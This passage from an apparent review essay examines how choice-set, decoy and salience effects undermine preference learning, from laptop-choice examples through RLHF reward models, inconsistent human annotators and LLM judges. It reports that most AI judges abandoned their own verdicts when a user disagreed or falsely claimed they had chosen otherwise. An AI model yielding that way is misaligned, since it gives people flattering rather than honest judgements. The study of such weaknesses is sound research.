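If Maria's desires are vague in this way, she may have to settle on A or B, but neither of her choices was a mistake. Purification is more convincing when a specific error or missing fact explains the conflict. With Hsee and colleagues' CD changers, for example, the rankings agreed once people knew what counted as a lot of distortion.

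### A ranking with gaps

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid the question of what people really want. Their rule uses only choices:

x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is also available.

Maria chose B from the pair and A from the larger set, so neither laptop ranks above the other. If she also picks A over D and B over D when those are the only options, both A and B rank above D. The result is a partial ranking, which keeps the preferences that never conflict and leaves A and B unranked relative to each other. Both then count as acceptable choices from the pair, even though she never picked A from it. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with the example of a shopper who chooses strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when thirty flavors are on display. Strawberry might still be the best choice from the thirty, because the shopper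 may have been overwhelmed by so many options.

The ranking can't go in a circle. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, a person who had to choose one of the three would have no option left, because they never choose B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available. This holds even for someone whose choices from pairs do go in a circle, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. If that person picks A from the full set, A still ranks above B and B above C, but neither A nor C ranks above the other, because the person chose C from the pair and A from the full set.

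The rule is strict when choices are noisy. If someone picks A over B 99 times in 100, the rule ranks neither above the other, because the person has sometimes picked B. We could relax it by ranking A above B whenever the person chooses A more often than B in every choice set that contains both. This version can't produce circles either, because a circle would require some option to be chosen more often than itself in the full set. It would also preserve the order of the 80–20 pair above.

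Under either version, once a learner has seen both options offered together, choices from additional sets can remove a ranking of the two but never restore one. Someone who has seen Maria choose only from pairs will therefore conclude that she firmly prefers B. Bernheim and Rangel do allow analysts to exclude choices that seem untrustworthy, such as those made in confusing conditions, but want them to state their reasons. Excluding the choice from the set with D would leave B ranked above A, while excluding the choice from the pair would leave A ranked above B, so the analyst may again have to decide which choice was the mistake.

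Thoma presents the approach as one way to avoid false precision, because the gaps it leaves can match real gaps in what people want. The drawback is that a recommender still has to show Maria something. It can safely exclude D, but it must either find some other basis for choosing between A and B or leave the choice to her.

### Preferences that people discover

Maria may not know yet which laptop suits her. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have coherent underlying preferences and discover them through practice. In his account, people's choices are biased when a task is unfamiliar but become stable with incentives and experience. Under this discovered preference hypothesis, the target for preference learning is the choice Maria would make after enough experience, and her first two choices are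 early attempts.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman replied that this treats rational choice as needing no explanation. He compared choice with vision, as Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. A psychologist who explained only the mistakes would miss how accurate vision works. Likewise, people's consistent choices may come from the same comparisons that make them susceptible to decoys.

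Most tests of the hypothesis have used repeated markets. The gap between what people will pay for an item and what they will accept to sell it usually shrinks as they gain experience. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, point out that this can happen even if nobody discovers anything. In one common kind of auction, buyers pay the second-highest bid, which in a group of ten is well above the typical bid. In the selling version, the price is the second-lowest amount asked, which is below the typical amount. If people merely drift toward the last price they saw, bids will rise, asking prices will fall, and the gap will close.

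Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) found evidence of such drift in auctions for coffee mugs. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it, bids fell and asking prices rose, so the gap grew. Loomes and colleagues call this drift "shaping", and designed their own experiment to control for it. The gap still shrank with repetition, but preference reversals, in which people choose a likely win over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot, did not fade.

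One reason may be that people in markets learn only from mistakes that cost them money. Someone who would be happy to pay up to $5 for a mug, but bids $8, will still get it for $4 if that is the market price, so they have no reason to correct the bid. Experimenters can teach consistency more forcefully by running people through money pumps until they stop losing, as Chu and Chu did in 1990. Their participants learned quickly and applied the lesson to new bets. But they could have stopped the losses by adjusting either their choices or their prices, so this may show only that people can learn to avoid a money pump.

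Trading also teaches people different things from using a product. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish learning how a market or survey works from learning one's own tastes. For example, Maria could learn all the rules of an auction without finding out whether a slow laptop would annoy her.

### Preferences made while choosing

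A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering the question. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking for a researcher to uncover. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) described how people choose without one. They pick from several strategies, such as weighing every attribute or comparing options only on the most important one, depending on the task and the effort each strategy takes. Maria might choose between two laptops by comparing only their speed, which favors B. With three, she might look for one that clearly beats another, which favors A. Both strategies reflect things she cares about, but neither involves looking up a stored ranking of A and B.

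Constructed preferences can still be informative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the human judgments used to train AI systems, note that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. But that figure is an average that depends on the mix of contexts. Suppose Maria always picks B when offered only A and B, and always picks A when D is also available. A learner will find that she prefers A 75% of the time if three quarters of the choices it sees include D, but only 25% of the time if a quarter do.

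More troublingly, constructed preferences may look exactly like stable ones. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported six experiments on how much people would pay for familiar products, or how they valued simple pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Before giving a value, participants considered an arbitrary number, in some cases taken from their social security number. This anchor strongly influenced their first valuations. Later valuations were consistent with the first and changed sensibly with quality or quantity.

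In a hypothetical example, someone with a low anchor might value an ordinary wine at $10 and a better one at $15, while someone with a high anchor might say $20 and $30. Both value the better wine 50% more, so an observer who saw only one person's prices would find nothing wrong. But a different starting number would have changed all of that person's prices. Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product did not reduce this effect, and that market forces did not necessarily reduce it either. They concluded that demand curves need not reveal consumers' true preferences.

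Later studies found weaker effects, and some found none. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate correlation between anchors and valuations, smaller than the early reports suggested. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis with 2,601 effect sizes, found a large overall effect across judgments in general, but a reduced effect or none when people merely encountered a number without comparing anything with it. So first valuations are probably partly arbitrary, though less so than the original experiments implied.

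This matters for Maria if her first choice affects later ones. Suppose she chose A because of D, took this as a sign that she cares about battery life, and then consistently chose laptops with long battery life. A learner would recover a stable and accurate description of her later choices, but those choices would still depend partly on what the shop had in stock on the first day.

### Stable weights under shifting salience

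Perhaps Maria's concern for each attribute stays the same and only her attention shifts. In Bordalo and colleagues' theory of the two wines, each attribute has a constant weight in the buyer's true utility function, but salience temporarily raises or lowers the weight the buyer gives it when choosing. Preference learning would then aim to recover the undistorted weights, which would also predict how Maria values laptops she has never seen.

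Suppose each point of speed is worth 1 to her and each point of battery life is worth w. A scores 6 for battery life and 2 for speed, and B scores 2 for battery life and 6 for speed, so A is better only if w is above 1. If w is really 0.9, A is worth 7.4 and B is worth 7.8. When D draws her attention to battery life and she treats w as 1.2, A seems worth 9.2 and B 8.4, so she chooses A. On this account she prefers B, and choosing A was a mistake.

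But choices from a single set reveal only the combined effect of weight and salience. If battery life counts 1.2 times as much as speed when D is present and 0.9 times as much when it is absent, her true weight could be either figure or one in between. Salience theory separates the two effects by specifying in advance how attention depends on the attributes, and algorithms can attempt this too. Infante and colleagues acknowledge that enough choices would then reveal the underlying weights, but they still criticize the theory because it treats the undistorted weights as what the buyer really wants. A model may need such weights to predict choices, but that does not show that they are what she really wants.

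A learner who doubts that any one weight is correct can keep the whole range. Bernheim and Rangel do this for coherent arbitrariness, counting one option as better only if it wins at both the lowest and the highest weight an anchor can produce. If w can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.2, neither A nor B counts as better. A laptop that scores 6 for battery life and 4 for speed beats both at every weight in that range, and it beats B by at least 1.6 points. The learner therefore leaves close pairs such as A and B undecided but keeps the firm preferences.

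### What people would endorse

We could show Maria both choices and ask which she stands by, instead of inferring which was the mistake. Kahneman defended a version of this in 2015, in emails that Sugden later published. People often feel that some of their choices express their "true self" better than others, such as those they make when they are calm and have time to think. On this view, people select the context themselves, and nobody has to assume that they are perfectly rational underneath.

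Kahneman's example was a theatergoer who has lost either a ticket or its price in cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. People are more willing to buy after losing cash. When he informally asked both questions in a row, people who began with the lost ticket often said no, then yes about the cash. Those who began with the cash said yes both times. He took this as a sign that people trust their answer about the cash more. The same pattern could also arise because saying yes about the cash makes a later refusal look inconsistent, even if people have no true preference.

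Reflection doesn't always resolve conflicting choices. In a problem about a deadly disease, people choose differently between the same two programs depending on whether the description counts lives saved or lives lost. Kahneman found that people who saw their conflicting choices were "dumbfounded" and had no sense that one description revealed their preference better. He accepted that a person may have no true preference in such cases. Sugden suspects such cases are common, and adds that people's views about which context expresses their true self may also depend on context.

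The statistician Leonard Savage provided a careful example of reflection in 1954, when he found that his own choices violated his theory of rational decision. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. To examine the conflict, he rewrote each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

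| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Its alternative | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 11% chance of $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 10% chance of $2,500,000 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair of gambles, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage chooses, and on the other eleven tickets the two decisions are identical. He concluded that he should choose the same way in both, and changed his second choice to the 11% chance of $500,000. He could equally have made his choices consistent by changing the first. Thoma suspects that often nothing in a person's attitudes determines which change reflects them better. Even when reflection doesn't uncover an existing preference, it can create one that the person stands by afterward.

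In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow normative standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of targeting individual preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. A standard for a shopping assistant might forbid it to display D merely to sell A, and require it to explain that A lasts longer while B is faster. The assistant could follow these rules without knowing which laptop Maria prefers, though it would still need to learn some things about her, such as how often she works away from a socket. Since decoys also affect moral choices, people's judgments about the standards may depend on which alternatives they consider.

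### Evidence that would separate the candidates

A researcher could learn more about Maria by letting her use the laptops, changing which options she chooses from, and comparing her with similar buyers who began differently. The table lists results that would favor each target.

| Possible result | Target it favors |
|---|---|
| Correcting a specific misunderstanding makes her choices agree | A true preference hidden by error |
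| Her conflicts persist, but only between a few close options | A partial ranking |
| Buyers like her who start with different choice sets converge after using both laptops | A discovered preference |
| Those buyers each become consistent but stay apart | A constructed preference that began arbitrarily |
| Weights estimated from some choice sets predict her choices in new ones, after allowing for salience | Stable attribute weights |
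| She endorses the same choice in whatever order she sees the two, and later keeps to it | Reflective endorsement |

The case for role-based standards depends less on her choices than on whether the people affected can agree on what an assistant should do.

Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, came close to running such a test. They wanted to separate constructed preferences from inherent ones, meaning stable dispositions that people can develop through experience. Participants chose between jobs that involved counting shapes on a screen. One job might have three screens of 16 shapes and another two screens of 24, so the total was the same but the first was longer and the second harder. Participants had to do the jobs they chose in some blocks but not in others.

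The first experiment analyzed 159 participants. Those who began by choosing between jobs without doing them split about evenly between the two main ones. Once they had to do the jobs they picked, the share choosing the longer, easier one fell to about 34%. Participants who did their chosen jobs from the beginning favored the shorter one throughout, even after they no longer had to do the work. Experience brought the two groups to similar preferences and the change lasted, which is good evidence for discovered preferences, at least about tedious work.

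The choice set still mattered after people gained experience, but unexpectedly in the opposite direction to the compromise effect. Among those who did the jobs from the start, 56% chose the shorter of the two main jobs when the third option was longer and easier than either. When the third option was even shorter and harder, only 20% chose the shorter main job and 52% chose the third option. Liu and Trueblood conclude that people probably still judge options relative to one another after they have learned what they like.

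That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. If people have learned that they dislike long jobs, an even shorter job will take most of its share from the shorter of the other two, as the blue bus takes riders from the red one. Neither main job gained share when an extreme one was added, which is consistent with regularity. Liu and Trueblood themselves suggest that participants learned how much each attribute mattered to them, and their simulations with unequal weights reproduced the choices well. The experiment therefore also supports stable attribute weights.

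Some answers may reflect no preference at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which at least reflect considerations the person cares about. They suggest checking whether an answer stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what the person does. Preferences are most likely to pass these checks when one option is clearly better. Answers that show coherent arbitrariness could also pass most of them, so to detect those a researcher would need to randomly assign people to different starting points as well.

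## What comparison data reveal about annotators and AI judges

A reward model gives each output one score, even if people ranked two outputs differently depending on which other outputs were shown. When their rankings changed in this way, the mix of choice sets in the training data can determine which of the two scores higher.

### Fitting one score to shifting choices

Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer x over answer y, but when a third answer, z, is also available, 40% of similar annotators choose x, 55% choose y and 5% choose z. This violates regularity, because adding z raises y's share from 40% to 55%. This might happen if z is a worse version of y.

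A developer who fits Luce scores to both kinds of data must use the same odds of x to y for both. Since both answers appear in every choice set, the best-fitting odds are the ratio of the total number of times people chose x to the total for y. With 100 choices from each set, people chose x 60 + 40 = 100 times and y 40 + 55 = 95 times.

| Choices from {x, y} | Choices from {x, y, z} | Total for x | Total for y | Predicted chance that x beats y |
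|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| 100 | 300 | 180 | 205 | 47% |
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 55 | 42% |

The annotators behave the same way in every row, but the ranking reverses once the data contain more than four choices from the larger set for every three from the pair. Collecting more data in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise, but it still depends just as much on those proportions. The scores are also a compromise that fits neither set. With equal amounts of data from each, they predict that 51% will choose x from the pair, but 60% do. They also predict that x will beat y by 49% to 46% in the larger set, but y wins by 55% to 40%.

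The scores of x and y differ by only about 0.05 in the second row and 0.13 in the third. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will pick x every time after training on one mix and y every time after the other.

A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons will not see any of this. The reward model will give x a 60% chance of being chosen and will predict new pairs correctly, but its predictions will be wrong when someone sees x, y and z together.

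### Perverse incentives from similar responses

The learned ranking can also depend on the choice sets even when nobody's values shift. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then train an AI system to earn high scores from it.

In their simplest example, 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and nobody cares which response of their favorite kind they get. Annotators choose among two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The majority splits evenly between its two, as riders do between the red and blue buses, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Luce scores fitted to these shares put the less popular kind of response ahead by ln(4/3), or about 0.29, although 60% of people would choose either of the others over it. A system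 trained to maximise the score learns to write the kind of response that most people don't want.

The popular kind can suffer because the system already produces it often. Annotators usually judge responses that the system itself wrote, so if it mostly writes the popular kind, many choice sets will contain several responses of that kind, and they will divide its supporters. Xu and colleagues give an exact condition for a simplified case in which all responses of one kind share a score. Suppose the system writes the popular kind with probability ζ and each choice set has k responses. With enough data, training favors the unpopular kind if the popular kind's share of supporters is below

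F = (ζ − ζᵏ) / (1 − ζᵏ − (1 − ζ)ᵏ)

F is the average proportion of popular responses in choice sets that contain both kinds. When annotators choose between two responses, F is always one half, so 60% support is enough. If the system writes the popular kind 80% of the time and annotators choose from four responses, F is about 66%. Support of 60% is then too low, and after training on enough data the system writes almost only the unpopular kind.

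Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on real text, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. They used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, asking it to pick a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. These simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on the pairs predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. One trained on the sets of four did worse than guessing, because it scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. As before, the 70% was divided among three answers, so each GPT-4 answer was chosen about 23% of the time, less than the 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

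This failure results from a combination of differences between people, near-duplicate responses and a reward model that assumes IIA. Each person in the theory has fixed values. The data also satisfy regularity, because a popular response's share falls from 60% to 30% when a near-duplicate is added. In the invented data above, y's share rose instead. If the ranking changes with the size of the choice sets, a developer should therefore check whether adding an option raised another option's share, or show the same annotators both sets, before concluding that anyone's preferences changed.

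Standard reward learning from pairs avoids this failure, but not all preference data come in pairs. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several messages to a human agent helping a customer. The agent sends one, and developers can use that choice as training data.

Some methods fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to make a system's responses reflect the diversity of people's preferences, uses the system's probability of writing a response as that response's score. Suppose people prefer one answer to another by 60 to 40, and there are 10 ways to word the popular answer and 100 ways to word the other. Training makes each wording of the popular answer 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the system gives the popular answer only 13% of the time (15 out of 115). Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long responses,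 because there are more ways to word them.

### Ratings against rankings

Testing whether human annotators behave like the invented ones would require showing people the same two responses with and without a third. The main human studies of AI feedback have varied other things, such as the form of the question.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of ratings with rankings. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw the responses in pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined the answers of three workers for each item, converted the ratings into rankings, and checked whether the two methods agreed. They also gave GPT-3.5 both tasks.

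| Result | Human annotators, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods give the same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One gives a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| They give opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and rankings disagreed in 59.4% of human comparisons and 58% of GPT-3.5's. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Most of these disagreements involved a tie. When human annotators picked a winner under both methods, they picked different winners in about a third of cases.

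Even that may have little to do with the method, because different people did the rating and the ranking. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one annotator's rankings matched the majority of three others who did the same task. They found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring rule, the ratings and rankings in the table agree about 63% of the time, so changing the method seems to have made about as much difference as changing the annotator. The comparison is not quite fair, since the average of three people should be more reliable than one person's answer, so the method may still have had some effect.

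Differences between people can't explain the results for GPT-3.5, because it did both tasks. But its ratings clustered at 5 and 6, which produced many ties. In the ranking task, the researchers also recorded a tie whenever the model changed its answer after they swapped the order of the two responses. Many of its supposed ties therefore reflected the effect of order rather than a judgment that the responses were equally good.

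In a further test, the researchers collected 1-to-7 ratings for both responses side by side. These ratings implied a different ranking from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. The test closely resembles Hsee's comparison of joint and separate evaluation, since the scale stays the same and only the presence of the other response changes. Some of the disagreement could again be ordinary variation, but annotators' comments suggest that they relied on different attributes in some cases. In one pair, those who ranked the responses liked the second for its density and found the first dull, while those who rated them separately marked the second down for being dense and not following the instructions.

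Whether people rated or ranked responses also affected which system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on feedback from GPT-3.5, one on ratings and one on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then evaluated these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people ranked the responses in pairs, the rankings-trained reward model raised the small model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the ratings-trained one. When people rated responses individually, the gains were 4.3 points with the rankings-trained model and 5 with the ratings-trained one. The rankings-trained model no longer had a clear lead, but the 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the ratings-trained model was better.

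### Changed questions, swapped answers and repeated ratings

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had the unusual advantage of knowing what their participants were meant to value. They taught people a delivery game in which players lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. One route might have collected more points so far while the other headed efficiently for the destination, so a person could reasonably prefer either, depending on whether they judged the points earned or the quality of the decisions.

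Displaying the relevant figure beside each route clearly steered people toward one standard or the other, in groups of about 40. Training people to calculate the figure also had a clear effect, in groups of 10. Changing only the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly toward counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant change, but these groups had only nine people each.

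These resemble salience effects, because the interface changed what people paid attention to. They are not choice-set effects, since the choice sets and the value of each outcome stayed the same. They matter for reward learning because a developer who assumes that annotators are counting points will draw the wrong conclusions if the annotators are judging decisions. The experiments used a simple game, though, so the effects may differ when annotators read two paragraphs of advice.

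In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. A later page sometimes showed them one response and asked why they had chosen it, but in four of the 20 trials it was the one they had rejected. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never reported one. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected response. For example, one person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other response for a factual claim that only it contained.

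People can notice a switch without reporting it. Some participants gave reasons that still matched their original choice, and nine who had reported none of the switches described the trick in a questionnaire afterward. Participants also could not see the two responses together again, so forgetting which unfamiliar text they had chosen could explain much of the result.

Wu's result is better evidence against relying on annotators' explanations than against relying on their choices. The experiment doesn't show that annotators would choose differently on another occasion, and in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, so the developer records the original choice. The experiment also doesn't change the choice set.

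Wu also tested the effect of unstable labels by reversing some of the labels in a large public comparison dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing a random 10% lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. Reversing 16% halved the average difference between that model's scores for preferred and rejected responses, while the same reduction in the larger model required reversing 33%. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss of information.

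The choice of which labels to reverse also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences almost destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. This is a reason to worry about context effects, which also act mainly on close pairs. But Wu reversed all the selected labels, whereas a decoy would change only some people's answers.

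Repeated ratings are more direct evidence that individual annotators are inconsistent. In one data set that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, an annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and one of them gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems but 0 to a reworded version. When the same person rated two prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale in 16.7% of cases.

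Dropping the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any large group would change some close verdicts, so the direction of the change is more informative. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings more permissive. But the scale itself may explain part of this link, because someone who rates nearly everything 100 will look both consistent and strict, even if they haven't thought carefully about each prompt.

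These ratings are unstable over time and across wordings. None of these four human studies added a third response to a fixed pair, so none shows that human annotators of AI outputs are subject to the attraction effect or any other choice-set effect. Xu and colleagues varied the number of responses, but their annotators were simulated.

A controlled decoy test would be simple to run. A researcher could randomly assign annotators to choose either between a detailed answer and a brief one, or among those two and a third answer that is as detailed as the first but contains a mistake. The researcher could then check whether the first answer's share of all choices is higher when the third is included.

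Shopping experiments give mixed hints about how decoys would affect annotators. Decoys had little effect when people formed an overall impression of a taste or a photograph, and annotators may judge text the same way. But decoys work best on close choices, and people often find two AI responses hard to rank.

### When AI judges compare responses

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to label training data or evaluate other models. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features of a response sway these judges. They had four open models from the Llama and Qwen families either compare two responses or score each one separately from 1 to 7.

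For each pair, the researchers recorded which response a judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the rejected response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its factual content, and had the judge evaluate the pair again. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when it compared the two side by side, but in only about 9% when it scored them separately. The rates for individual models and features ranged from 25.5% to 42.5% with comparisons and from 7% to 12% with separate scores.

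This result shows that the evaluation mode can determine how much an attribute counts. It is not a choice-set effect, because the researchers edited one of the responses. In Hsee's experiments, seeing two dictionaries together helped people take account of the number of entries, a useful quality. Here, comparing two responses led the judges to give more weight to tone, which they were supposed to ignore.

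One reason may be that comparison makes small differences harder to overlook. When the researchers created pairs of responses that followed instructions equally well, judges scoring each response separately gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. The same judges called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, even though ties were allowed. If two responses differ only in tone, tone is the only difference a judge can use to pick a winner.

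Scores might also change less because they are too coarse to register small differences, including useful ones. Tripathi and colleagues checked this by pairing a response that followed every instruction with a more assertive one that broke some of them. Separate scoring still identified the better response, but direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions. At least for a task with clear rules, insensitivity to quality did not explain why the scores were stable.

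AI judges can also be swayed by what users tell them. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two responses and explain why, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some models apparently relied on their earlier reasoning, which they could reread. When the first answer contained only a choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Most models changed their choice when the user openly disagreed. When Wu told 13 models that the other response was much better, the median model switched 91% of the time.

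Details of the situation can similarly influence which products a model chooses. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Before the choice, a short passage suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. The average model chose the expensive product more than twice as often when the passage suggested a treat.

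Some of that is reasonable. A user who says they have earned a small reward gives an assistant a reason to suggest the nicer jam. Responding to other cues is harder to defend. Models chose the expensive product 36% more often when the buyer was paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account, although the buyer could keep any unspent money either way.

The cues did not reliably have the effects that theories of human attention predict. Those theories predict that a cue suggesting a treat will make people give more weight to quality and less to price. Sun and colleagues found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. A developer who uses such a theory to correct for salience in an AI judge may therefore make the wrong correction. The two products stayed the same, so these effects came from salience and the described situation.

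### What happens when an AI judge gets another option

In an appendix, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the available alternatives change how an AI judge ranks two responses. They asked two Llama 3 models to rank responses to the same prompt, three at a time. The sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} both contain A and B, so a judge with fixed values should rank those two in the same order each time. The table shows how often the order reversed.

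| Judge | Changed response listed last | Changed response listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

These reversals go against IIA, but some may be noise. The test doesn't compare them with how often a judge would reverse A and B for an unrelated reason, such as a trivial change to the prompt. The third responses were not designed as decoys, so the results don't show whether they helped similar responses, hurt them, or distracted the judge. The higher rates when the changed response came first suggest that position also mattered.

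In October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju published a more careful test, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, of Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls to the model. Most of the texts were requests from customers or users, which Jev had to classify by purpose.

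For each text, the researchers first offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. They repeated the calls with the labels in different orders to separate the effect of the new option from random variation and position effects. They measured the shifts on the closer cases, in which Jev gave each of the original labels a probability of at least 5%.

Every type of added option shifted the odds between the original two by more than random variation did. In the two main data sets, the typical shift in log odds was between 0.20 and 0.52. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%. Even a label from an unrelated subject had an effect, although Jev gave it a probability of at most 0.1%. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical shift reached about 1.0, and accuracy across all texts fell from 85% to 81%.

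A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, which helped the correct one. This is the similarity effect, not the attraction effect, but the researchers didn't test dominated decoys. They leave that to future work, along with a test of regularity and a comparison with people.

They also recreated the two-bus problem by adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. The table shows the average probabilities and the predictions of Luce's rule and Tversky's elimination by aspects, based on the first row.

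| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, two options | 66% | 34% | not offered |
| Jev, paraphrase added | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Luce's rule | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects | 66% | 17% | 17% |

Jev's probabilities for the correct label were close to those predicted by elimination by aspects, so adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer took little probability from the correct one. This violation of IIA made Jev a better judge in this case, although it didn't treat the two wordings of the wrong answer as equals. A small model that scored every option independently stayed close to Luce's rule. The odds between its original two options hardly changed, so the paraphrase took a substantial share of the probability from the correct label.

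The researchers also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, which almost eliminated the influence of the other options. However, picking the label with the highest probability of a yes was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev choose from the list. So although separate evaluation made the AI judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study harder to mislead, a judgement that stays the same when the alternatives change is not necessarily better.

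Rajput and colleagues could check this because every text had a correct label, which comparisons between two essays or two pieces of advice often lack.

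## Methods that learn preferences together with their context

A standard reward model gives an answer the same score whatever appears beside it, but every kind of label that Rajput and colleagues added shifted Jev's odds between the original two labels. Researchers have built models between these extremes, each of which lets something change with the choice set, such as an option's score or the weight of an attribute, and keeps the rest fixed. What a model lets change determines which context effects it can reproduce and what data a developer needs to fit it.

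### A term for every other option

In the context-dependent model of Seshadri and colleagues, every other option in the choice set adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to an option's score. If u(x, z) is the amount that z adds to the score of x, then

score of x in S = sum of u(x, z) over all the other options z in S

The exponentials of the scores give the choice probabilities, as in the multinomial logit model.

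The invented annotators of the previous section chose x over y 60% of the time, but split 40%, 55% and 5% when z was also available. The log odds of x over y are ln(60/40) = 0.405 in the pair and ln(40/55) = −0.318 in the larger set. Only z differs between the sets, so

u(x, z) − u(y, z) = −0.318 − 0.405 ≈ −0.72

Luce scores could only fit a compromise between the two sets, but the context-dependent random utility model fits both exactly, including the rise in y's share that violates regularity. Despite its name, it isn't a random utility model in the usual sense, because the distribution of an option's value changes with the choice set. The choices don't show whether z lowers x's score or raises y's, since either would have the same effect.

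The exact fit is not evidence for the model. With three answers, the model has five free parameters, and the three pairs and the full set contain only five independent probabilities, so it can fit any data. It makes predictions only when there is a fourth answer, because it assumes that effects add up. If w on its own shifts the log odds by +0.30, then adding both z and w should leave x and y almost equally likely, with log odds of −0.02. A second copy of z should shift the log odds as much as the first did, reducing x's share of x and y combined from 42% to 26%, and a third copy should reduce it to 15%. Marini and Paglieri found that more than two decoys undermined the attraction effect, a pattern this model can't represent.

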